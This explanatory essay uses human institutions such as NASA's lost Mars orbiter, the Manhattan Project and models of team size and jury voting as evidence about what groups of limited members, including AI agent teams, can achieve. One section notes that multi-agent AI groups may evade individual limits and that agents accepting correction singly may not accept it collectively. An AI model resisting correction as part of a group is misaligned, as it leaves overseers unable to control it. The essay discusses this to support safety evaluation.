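# Large Human Institutions as Evidence of What Many Limited Members Can Do Together

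## The question and the terms it needs

Firms, government agencies, armies and research laboratories are groups of people who divide a task and work on it under some common direction. Economists, psychologists and engineers have long studied how much such groups gain from their size. AI safety researchers now study this too, because companies run AI systems in groups and human institutions are the longest record of what many limited minds can do together.

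That record includes both successes and failures, sometimes within one project. In December 1998 NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars. Nobody could have designed, built, launched and steered it alone. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, the contractor Lockheed Martin and several science teams did so together, but then lost the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to ground software that gave the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, where the specification required newton-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. Over nine months the errors added up, and the orbiter reached Mars at an altitude of about 57 kilometers instead of the planned 226, too low to survive.

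Any engineer on the project could have spotted the mistake by comparing the file with the specification, and people nearly did find it. The navigators noticed that something was off within a week of first using the files in April 1999. The spacecraft's own computer used the right units and sent its figures to Earth, but the navigators did not know about those figures until long after launch. They handled the conflict in the data by e-mail instead of through the project's formal problem reports, and nobody resolved it. In NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, Edward Weiler, then the agency's head of space science, blamed the checks that should have caught the error more than the error itself.

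### Throughput and the capability ceiling

If each member's ability is fixed, how does a group's ability change as more members are organized into it? The answer depends on whether "ability" means throughput or capability ceiling. *Throughput* is how much work of a given difficulty a group completes in a given time. The *capability ceiling* is the hardest task a group can complete, however long it takes.

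Ten accountants file roughly ten times as many tax returns as one, because any of them can complete any return without help from the others. But ten accountants are no better than one at proving a theorem if the proof requires a step that none of them can work out.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys groups as a possible precedent for powerful AI. One of its examples is a hospital, which performs many more kinds of procedure than any one person in it. A hospital can carry out a transplant that needs a surgeon, an anesthetist and a tissue laboratory, though none of them could do it alone. Organization therefore sometimes raises the ceiling on what people can do, and the interesting question is when, and by how much.

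Deadlines make the two quantities hard to tell apart in practice. If an audit would take one accountant three years but is legally due in one year, only a team can finish it on time. Only throughput has changed, but the team seems able to do something its members cannot.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between three ways a system could far exceed the human mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it is not necessarily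 faster at other work.

Institutions fit the collective form of superintelligence but fall short of Bostrom's threshold. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires performance that far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and current systems include firms and states. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, accordingly calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. The article also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

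The physicist example is about the ceiling, and it is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment. A reader who commented on the AISafety.info article has the opposite intuition. The commenter grants that many minds merely working in parallel may be stuck at the level of one, but thinks sufficiently clever organization might let many ordinary minds emulate a greater one. The analogy to neurons is somewhat persuasive, since no neuron understands relativity either, but it shows only that simple parts can form a clever whole. It doesn't show whether people can be such parts, given the ways they have of communicating.

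*Superintelligence 5* gives a reason to expect less from adding people than from making one person faster. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs a task that can be divided, and its members must spend effort communicating. The guide accepts as a counterexample that groups often combine different knowledge and approaches, but notes that a single fast system could have varied approaches too. It also says that companies are slow compared with their own employees. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company can contribute intelligence only through procedures and incentives it set up months or years earlier.

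Another objection to treating corporations as superhuman, which also fits the Mars orbiter, comes from a commenter on the AI Impacts survey. The commenter points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake. An agent that was truly superhuman at pursuing its goals would have made such improvements before outsiders could spot them. AI Impacts replied that this kind of efficiency is relative, and that companies may still be useful precedents for attempts to constrain a powerful agent in advance. Both points seem right. An institution can be far better than its members at one task and worse at another, so a single score for its intelligence would be of little use.

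### How a group can outdo its members

The AI Impacts survey lists the mechanisms by which a group might beat an individual at mental work. They differ in what they raise.

The simplest is adding up members' work, as with the accountants. This raises throughput but not the ceiling. Even throughput rarely grows in proportion to the number of members, because of *coordination cost*, the time and effort that members spend informing, waiting for, checking and correcting each other. In extreme cases this cost exceeds the gain from extra members. This is the idea behind Brooks's law, Frederick Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

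Specialization can raise both. In the survey's example, making a pencil involves so many processes that one person would need a very long time to learn them all. A group whose members each learn one process produces pencils sooner, and if learning them all would take longer than a lifetime, the group produces something that no member could make alone. Teaching helps in the same way, since showing someone a method usually takes less effort than letting them rediscover it.

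Error correction matters most on long tasks. Suppose a worker has a 1% chance of making an unnoticed mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, and any one mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting through a thousand steps is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a colleague who is no cleverer than the worker catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the error rate falls to one step in a thousand and the chance of success rises to about 37%. This works only if the colleague sees what the worker misses, and there is some old evidence that people do. AI Impacts cites a 1932 study by Marjorie Shaw in which groups of four tackled reasoning problems. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

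If the errors of *n* people are independent and do not lean in a common direction, averaging their estimates shrinks the typical error by a factor of about the square root of *n*. The average of a hundred guesses is therefore about ten times as precise as a single guess. Averaging does not reduce errors that everyone shares. It also works only on quantities, such as a weight, a price or a date, and cannot be applied to failed attempts at a proof.

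Groups can instead compare answers and adopt the most credible one, as trivia teams do. The group can then answer correctly if any one member knows the answer, provided that the others recognize it as right. This method suits mathematics much better than corporate strategy, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding it.

In most of the experiments that AI Impacts collected, groups did better than individuals, though AI Impacts describes its survey as incomplete. The advantage did not always grow with group size. In one study of "twenty questions" puzzles, groups of four did no better than pairs.

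### Why the ceiling matters for AI safety

An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code, files and messages. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it is currently working from). One model can run as many instances. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic of one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running the same model. Starting from 47 lemmas that an earlier project had proved, the team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes where this may lead as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of fast, highly capable instances able to work together.

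Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack from start to finish. The developer gives the task to one agent, sees it fail, and concludes that the model is safe to release. If organization raises only throughput, that conclusion mostly stands. A thousand instances would produce a thousand failures, or many small attacks of the sort one instance can manage. Those attacks would be a real problem, but the test gives some means of estimating it. If organization raises the ceiling, a thousand instances may succeed where one failed, and the developer was wrong to test only a single agent.

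In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers developed most safety methods for a single powerful system, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, will arrive as one system. They argue for also taking seriously a "patchwork" AGI, made of agents that each fall short of that level but have complementary skills. They model it on the human corporation or research institute, and propose watching for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, in other words, a rise in the capability ceiling.

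Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how groups of AI systems could become dangerous. An individual system may be safe because it has a narrow field of application or lacks long-term memory and planning, and a group may overcome those limits. They called such discussions quite speculative, but by August 2026 the concern had become more practical. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that safety properties often fail to carry over from members to groups, so agents that each accept correction may not accept it collectively. Anderson adds that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system in the configuration in which it will run and over many rounds of interaction, which costs much more than testing one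 agent.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much groups add, and people disagree about that. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel will dramatically increase capability.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how fast the effort of coordination must grow if every member talks to every other. Finding out whether real members do this requires observation.

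Case histories of large projects, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, are the best evidence on the ceiling. If an organization did something that clearly no member could have done alone, organization can raise the ceiling at least that far. But historians cannot rerun a project with half the staff, and they have trouble separating the effect of organization from the effects of money, talent or a problem that was ready to be solved.

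Economic and software data cover thousands of firms or projects and sometimes include failures. They mostly measure throughput, because statisticians can count output per worker. They also make it easy to confuse cause and effect. Managers put more people on harder projects, so large teams can look unproductive because their work was harder.

Experiments on human groups solve that problem by randomly assigning people to work alone or together, but they do so on a small scale. In a typical experiment, a handful of strangers spend an hour or so on a puzzle whose answer the experimenter already knows. These results are informative about error correction and averaging, but provide almost no evidence about what forty thousand people can do in three years.

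Researchers can compare a team of AI agents with an exact copy of one of its members, which no one has ever been able to do with people. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work either alone or as a small company, in which one instance acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight hires. The company also wrote far more text, and when the researchers let the single agent write as much, it recovered about four fifths of the company's gain across their benchmarks. Most of the benefit therefore came from doing more work, and the company's clearest advantage was finishing about three times sooner. Some of the remaining fifth could come from organization raising the ceiling on what the group can do.

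Such results do not carry over reliably from one model to another. When two models without this training were put in the same company structure, each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents at building software, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

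All the historical evidence is skewed towards success, because institutions that survive and succeed leave archives, memoirs and business-school cases, while those that dissolve early leave very little. If a hundred equally able groups each attempt something with a one-in-twenty chance of success, about five will succeed. Historians will study those five, and whatever they had in common, such as a forceful director or a flat hierarchy, will look like the cause. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* made the same mistake in arguing that the number of intellectuals hardly matters to producing genius, since Europe in 1700 and Athens in the fourth century BC had few and still produced Newton and Aristotle. Another commenter replied that the first had picked those places because they had Newton and Aristotle.

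Spectacular failures attract attention, as famous successes do, and the loss of the Mars orbiter led to a board of inquiry within weeks. The cases most likely to be overlooked are those in which a large organization spent its budget and achieved about as much as a much smaller one would have. A famous success is therefore good evidence that organization *can* increase what people are able to achieve, but poor evidence of how often it does.

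## Theories of how groups gain and lose from size

Economists and mathematicians have built simple models of why a group's results might grow faster or slower than its membership. Five of these models, along with two broader arguments about conflicting interests and scattered knowledge, cover most of the subject. Each model describes one or two mechanisms exactly and leaves out almost everything else about real institutions. Working through the models with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter.

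### Specialization against coordination

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. A city has enough patients to keep a heart surgeon busy, but a village doesn't. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, Becker and Murphy (1994) argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually sets a tighter limit.

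All workers in their model start identical. The product requires many tasks, and the slowest task limits output, since extra pencil lead is useless without wood. A team of *n* people shares the tasks equally. Members of a larger team each have fewer tasks and more time for each one, so they can spend some of that time learning to do it better and then use the skill more often. Before coordination costs, output per member is therefore B = A × *n*^θ, where A is higher in societies with more general knowledge and θ measures the productivity gain from time spent learning. Without coordination costs, everyone in the market should join a single team.

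But each member also bears a coordination cost C, which rises with *n*. The best team size is the one at which an extra member would add as much to C as to B. Suppose that B is 100 times the square root of *n*, and that each colleague adds 5 units to a member's C. The team's total coordination cost then grows with the number of pairs in the team, as in Brooks's law. A lone worker produces 100. In a team of 100, which is the best size, each member produces 1,000 and loses 495 to coordination, leaving 505. In a team of 400, each produces 2,000 and loses 1,995, leaving 5. The team of 400 as a whole achieves much less than the team of 100.

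If dealing with a colleague cost half as much, the best team size would be 400 and each member would net about 1,000. Greater general knowledge also increases the best team size, because it makes specialized learning more productive. Becker and Murphy point to American medicine, where probably no more than 15% of physicians specialized in the nineteenth century and over 75% did by the late twentieth.

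They use pediatricians to show the limits of specialization. A doctor who treated a single childhood disease would know it better, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Most pediatricians are therefore generalists. Some do specialize in conditions such as cancer and liver disease, which take so much knowledge to detect and treat that the extra coordination is worthwhile.

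As written, the model is about throughput, because one worker can make the product alone, but slowly. It applies to the capability ceiling only when one person could not learn all the skills in a lifetime, as in the pencil example. The model also assumes that all the tasks can be done at the same time, but some work consists of steps that must be done in order, and extra people cannot speed those up.

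### Passing hard problems upward

In Becker and Murphy's model, everyone knows which task belongs to whom, but people often find out how hard a problem is only when they fail to solve it. Garicano (2000) shows in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* that a hierarchy is a natural response when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who have learned to solve rarer or harder ones.

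Suppose 400 workers each face one problem a day and know how to solve 80% of the problems that come up. They pass the other 80 to experts, who can each hear 20 a day, so the organization needs four experts. The experts solve 60 of the 80 and pass 20 to one person at the top, who solves 16. These 405 people solve 396 of the day's 400 problems. To do as well without a hierarchy, all 400 workers would have to learn everything the person at the top knows, so the gain in throughput comes from saving them that study.

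Suppose an organization leaves four problems a day unsolved. If it doubles in size and its members know the same things, it will leave eight unsolved. Passing a problem upward gets it to the member who knows the answer, but it does not combine several people's partial knowledge into an answer that none of them had. On any one problem, the organization can therefore do no better than its most knowledgeable member.

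A hierarchy can still raise the ceiling indirectly, by changing what that member finds worth learning. A problem that a lone worker meets once in 400 days hardly justifies a year of study, but someone who takes questions from 400 workers may see it every day. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, describe this as using one's knowledge through other people's time. They estimate that hierarchy raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%, compared with lawyers who do not divide their work this way. They got this figure by fitting a model of this kind to data on earnings and organization, so it depends on the model being roughly right.

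The same arrangement gives some members less reason to learn. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) model people who differ in skill and find that organization widens the gap in knowledge between them, because low-skilled workers learn relatively less than they would on their own. A well-organized institution can therefore leave much of its members' potential unused.

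### Control loss across layers

In Garicano's model, questions and answers arrive intact. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, considered *control loss*, the share of a leader's intention that is lost or distorted at each layer of a hierarchy. Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat.

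van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out Williamson's model and extend it. Every manager directs *s* people, and each layer preserves a fraction α of the intention it receives. With L layers below the top, the bottom layer has *s*^L production workers, and α^L of the original intention reaches them. The organization's useful output is proportional to the product of the two, (α*s*)^L.

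If each manager supervises 7 people and there are six layers below the top, the bottom layer has 7^6 = 117,649 workers, with 19,608 managers above them. If each layer preserves 90% of the intention passed down to it, only 0.9^6, or 53%, of the leader's intention reaches the workers. They therefore do as much useful work as about 62,500 perfectly directed workers.

Nearly half the effort is wasted, but the organization can still produce more by growing. Each new layer multiplies the workforce by seven and reduces the useful work per person by only a tenth. With a seventh layer, the workforce would grow to 823,543 and the surviving intention would fall to 48%, so useful output would rise to the equivalent of about 394,000 workers. Output would shrink only if a layer preserved less than one seventh of the intention it received.

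The best size is finite because the firm pays workers whether or not their work serves the leader's purpose. Its cost per worker therefore stays about the same as layers are added, while useful output per worker falls. Suppose managers earn 40% more than the people directly below them, which brings the total wage bill to about 1.25 wages per production worker, and a perfectly directed worker produces goods worth 2.5 wages after the cost of materials. With six layers, a worker brings in 1.33 wages and the firm makes a profit of about 9,200 wages. With five layers, it makes more per worker but only about 3,800 in total. With seven, a worker brings in 1.20 wages and the firm loses money.

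This limit is very sensitive to the assumed numbers. If a perfectly directed worker produced goods worth 5 wages instead of 2.5, the most profitable firm would have twelve layers and nearly 14 billion workers, more people than there are on Earth. A control loss of 10% per layer therefore cannot explain the size of very profitable firms. Either real layers lose much more than that, or something else stops the growth. The model also implies that a government at war, which may value a result far above its cost, should accept waste that would bankrupt a firm.

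Williamson's formula treats a half-understood order as half as useful. That may be reasonable for digging a canal, but the Mars orbiter was lost because of one misunderstood unit of measurement. When a task fails unless the whole instruction gets through, 53% is closer to the chance of success. Extra layers then lower that chance, even though they add workers.

Another strong assumption is that nothing repairs the losses. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that with effective monitoring, errors need not build up and firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can never be more faithful than its original. They are right about a single chain of copies, but organizations often have more than one route for the same information. A manager who visits the factory floor can correct a report garbled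 three layers down. The Mars orbiter's navigators could have used the spacecraft's own thruster figures in the same way.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also add time to the model. A boss who is slightly misinformed asks slightly wrong questions, the answers misinform her further, and her next questions are worse. In eight of ten simulated runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds of decisions. The collapse appeared only after they made bad questions more damaging by raising question quality to the power of 1.2. It did not appear in their earlier version, in which answer quality was proportional to question quality. They justify the change with Bartlett's experiments, in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them, but the exponent doesn't come from those experiments. The simulation shows that such a spiral is possible but is little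 evidence of how common it is.

### The agency problem

Williamson's losses occur even when all subordinates want exactly what their leader wants, which is unusual. The *agency problem* is the loss that arises when members pursue interests different from the organization's.

Becker and Murphy count shirking among the costs of coordination and cite the economist Bengt Holmström for the point that people shirk more as their share of the team's output shrinks. Suppose an extra hour of work costs a member $20 worth of effort and earns the team $100, which the members share equally. A member of a team of four would get $25 and so works the extra hour, but a member of a team of ten would get only $10 and doesn't, even though the team as a whole would have gained. Becker and Murphy also mention "hold-up", in which a specialist whom everyone else depends on uses that position to demand a larger share.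 A bigger team of complementary specialists has more people who can do this.

Supervisors can watch for shirking, but they have interests of their own. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) surveys the arguments about this problem. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who developed the economic theory of agency, held that managers tend to prefer a large company to a profitable one and to keep spare cash inside it. Williamson added in later books that departments manipulate information to suit their own goals, and that projects continue after they have clearly failed.

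In Williamson's account, bonuses are a limited remedy because large ones threaten senior managers and payment by results can encourage the wrong behavior. Large firms therefore tend to pay for tenure and position. Canbäck concluded that the disadvantages of size were significant but that nobody had yet measured them coherently.

The agency problem mainly reduces how much work a group gets done. It can also limit how hard a task the group can complete, when success depends on someone reporting bad news that would harm their own career.

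### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Even perfectly loyal subordinates with perfect communication might be unable to tell their leaders everything the leaders need to know. Hayek (1945) made this argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the main difficulty is that nobody has full data on resources and people's wants, though planners often assume they have these data and only need to calculate how best to use the resources to meet the wants. The knowledge exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people, such as a shipper who knows which vessel is about to sail half empty.

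Friedrich Hayek proposed letting the people with local knowledge make the decisions, and using prices to convey the little they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users all over the world use less of it, though few of them need to know about the mine.

Hayek's argument allows for groups that can do much more than Garicano's hierarchy can. In the hierarchy, one person eventually holds the whole answer to each problem, whereas in a market the pattern of who produces what can use more knowledge than any participant could hold, and no one has to understand the whole pattern. Becker and Murphy accordingly use the word "team" for everyone who contributes to a product, including people in separate firms who trade with one another. They extend Hayek's argument by adding that people acquire specialized knowledge only if it pays them to, so an economy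 that makes poor use of prices will also end up with less knowledge to coordinate.

Prices work best for things that people trade repeatedly and can easily describe. The orbiter's navigators could not have learned from prices that a file was in the wrong units. Within a single project, people have to combine their knowledge by talking, writing or voting.

### Majority votes

The oldest mathematical argument for large groups is about voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers,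 to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 60%, which is more than the majority needs. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse. A majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so the group would do far better to follow one member picked at random.

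Voting therefore makes a group more reliable on questions that its members can already judge better than a coin toss. It does not produce new options, and it makes the group's answers worse on questions that mislead most people. But on long tasks, added reliability can let a group finish work that a lone member would almost always fail. A worker who makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps almost never completes a thousand steps alone, but if three such workers vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, they succeed about 74% of the time.

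The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues can outvote the expert. So the best committee may be a small one.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they have still heard the same witnesses and read the same newspapers. In a hypothetical court, the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, and each juror then votes correctly 70% of the time. In the other 20% of cases the evidence misleads, and each juror is right only 20% of the time. Each juror is therefore right 60% of the time overall. If the jurors voted independently with that accuracy, a jury of 101 would reach the right verdict in about 98% of cases. In this court it does so in only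 about 80%, and a jury of a million would do no better, because nearly every large jury gets the misleading cases wrong.

### Correlated members

*Effective team size* measures how much such shared influences cost. It is the number of independent members whose combined judgement would be as informative as that of the actual, correlated group. If N people each make an estimate, the estimates have the same variance σ² (the average squared error, if the estimates have no systematic bias), and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. For N independent people it would be σ² / N. Setting the two equal gives

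effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to correct for interviewing people who resemble one another, such as neighbors. The table gives its value for groups of different sizes.

| Members | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation ρ is only 0.1, a thousand people are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the first hundred provide nearly all of that. The group's effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people it has. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

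The limit of 1/ρ holds only if the correlation stays the same as the group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) fits the formula to teams of AI agents and also works out what happens if the correlation falls with size. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of N, for instance, effective size grows with the square root of N and has no upper limit. A group might achieve this by recruiting each new member from a different background, but not by recruiting more people from the same school.

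Effective team size describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right. In the court example, the correlation between jurors is about 0.17, and 101 jurors have an effective size of about six. Independent juries of five or seven, with jurors who are right 60% of the time, would reach the correct verdict about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the jury of 101.

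The limit set by effective size also applies only to groups that pool their judgement on a single question, not to groups that divide their labor. A thousand accountants who trained at the same school and share all the same misconceptions have an effective size near one when they vote on a point of tax law, but they still file a thousand times as many returns as one accountant. A low effective size is therefore a reason to divide a group's work rather than average its members' opinions.

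### Where the models disagree

The theories disagree most sharply about groups of identical people. In the voting models, people who always make the same mistakes gain nothing from one another. Becker and Murphy's workers also start out identical, but in the example above each became five times as productive by joining a team of 100. If near-identical members do much better on work they can divide and no better on single questions, each model is right about the kind of work it describes. If they gain little on either, the burden of coordination must outweigh the benefit of specialization.

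The theories also make different predictions about hard problems that few people can solve. Suppose each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of knowing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the others find the wrong answer more convincing. A majority vote will almost certainly fail. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 knows the answer, and a hierarchy like Garicano's will find it if the question reaches that person and the others defer. Larger groups should therefore do better than smaller ones on such problems if they look for expertise, and worse if they vote.

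The models also differ on what happens when communication improves. In Garicano's hierarchy, experts who answer questions faster can each serve more workers, so managers should have more subordinates. In Williamson's, more accurate messages make additional layers profitable, so hierarchies should grow taller. If Hayek is right, neither improvement will help much where the important knowledge is hard to put into a message.

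Finally, Becker and Murphy disagree with Williamson about what happens to an organization that grows past its best size. In Becker and Murphy's example, a single team's total output peaks at about 225 members and then falls, because each newcomer takes up everyone else's time. Williamson's organization wastes more of each worker's effort as it grows but still gets more done in total. A leader with a deadline and an almost unlimited budget should stop hiring at the peak in the first case but keep hiring in the second.

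## Case histories of very large projects

In 1942, General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. He had a deadline and an almost unlimited budget. He hired on a huge scale, and the project succeeded in under three years. No individual could have done the same in any length of time, so the project shows that organization can raise the limit on what people can achieve. Any further conclusions depend on which members did which work.

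### Half a million workers

In late 1942 the atomic bomb existed mostly on paper. The Manhattan Project's contractor workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, about 22 months after the project started. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes this figure from a once-secret report on the project's personnel. By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimates that about 485,000 of these came before the war ended in August 1945, or roughly one for every 250 Americans. His estimate assumes that the project replaced about 17% of its workers each month, and it may count some people twice.

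Total hires far exceeded peak employment because people kept leaving. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, turnover averaged 20% a month. At that rate, a site must hire about 2,400 people a year to keep 1,000 jobs filled. Three Hanford workers resigned for every one dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and only 2% of those who resigned complained about pay. Turnover was 17% a month in construction at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, but only 6.6% among the people who ran the plants there.

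A project can survive such losses only if most of its jobs don't depend on who holds them. A new carpenter or pipefitter could start work without learning what the previous one knew about the project. Adding workers was therefore much easier than on IBM's OS/360, the software project behind Brooks's law, where newcomers took up their colleagues' time.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most, a very small share of the Manhattan Project's workforce. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein attributes about 80% of the project's cost to the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and 4% to Los Alamos. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the organization to a large construction company, which bought land, signed contracts, built housing and hired subcontractors.

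### How the project grew so fast

Much of the 125,000-person organization that Groves led already existed inside companies such as DuPont, Union Carbide, General Electric, Chrysler and Westinghouse, which had their own engineers, managers and ways of working. Lenfle (2011) adds in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that President Roosevelt's full support gave the project almost unlimited resources and the help of American industry as a whole. A new organization without such backing would have had to compete with the rest of the war effort for steel, machinery and workers.

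The managers also saved time by starting work before they knew whether it would be useful. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. By November the project's leaders had nevertheless decided to go from research to full-scale production without a pilot stage. DuPont designed the Hanford plant while scientists were still doing the research it depended on.

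The Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once because nobody knew which would work. James Conant, a scientist overseeing the program, wrote in May 1942 that five methods of enriching uranium looked equally promising, and that dropping some of them might mean unknowingly choosing a slower one. The rule of Leslie Groves, who directed the project, was to build both if one method was good and another was promising.

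Trying several methods at once raises a project's chance of success, but each added method helps less than the one before. If each method independently has a 40% chance of working in time, a project with two methods has a 64% chance of success, rising to 78% with three and 87% with four. A fifth adds only about five percentage points. Economists at the RAND Corporation, who studied military research in the 1950s, concluded that the value of extra attempts falls quickly after three or four. The attempts must also differ enough that one obstacle will not stop them all, just as a majority vote helps only if voters make different mistakes.

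Lenfle shows that running the methods as competitors nearly failed. By the spring of 1944 the Manhattan Project had missed all its initial delivery schedules, and no enrichment method was performing well enough to supply the uranium needed for a bomb. Los Alamos then found that its preferred bomb design would work with uranium but not with plutonium, which left the project without a workable design for the plutonium it would soon have.

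The managers responded by reorganizing. They stopped treating the uranium plants as rivals and ran them in sequence, so that each plant's output became the next one's raw material. They also added a method they had rejected at the start and gave an engineering firm 90 days to build the plant for it. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, took two weeks to move the laboratory's resources to the backup design and set up committees to coordinate the work. He wound down the abandoned program so that, for the next month, the laboratory could return to it with a delay of no more than a month.

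Two conditions made these changes possible. The uranium plants all produced the same material at different levels of enrichment, so engineers could connect them without redesigning them. Someone also had to understand the whole project well enough to see that rival methods could be combined. Oppenheimer suggested using the rejected method to feed the other plants. He and Groves were among the few people who understood the project that broadly.

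### Whether secrecy slowed the work

Groves kept that overview from nearly everyone else. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees could have only the information they needed for their own jobs, and worked as far as possible in small teams that could not discuss one another's work. Security staff had blueprints split up so that no one could infer the purpose of the whole. Most workers did not know what their own plant was making, and managers gave workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false explanation.

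Groves thought secrecy made the project more efficient as well as safer, because it made people "stick to their knitting" and so reduced the effort of coordinating them. That is plausible for a construction crew or a machine operator, who can do a job well without knowing what it is for because someone else has already defined the task.

Many of the scientists disagreed with the secrecy between units. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had stopped people from realizing they could make enough enriched uranium for bombs, and that they could have had the uranium eighteen months earlier. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after about a month and said the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back." Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 exempting more people from the restrictions. Groves still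 limited exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos. A 1943 agreement listed the individuals who could share information and excluded whole subjects, including the project's timetable.

Szilard's figure of eighteen months is one participant's guess about what would have happened under different rules, and nobody can check it. Nobody can check Groves's claim of greater efficiency either, and he was defending his own policy. James Franck, a physicist who disliked the restrictions, conceded in September 1945 that the army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that secrecy had wasted talent and time. His concession went against his own preference, so his account is probably more reliable than Szilard's or Groves's.

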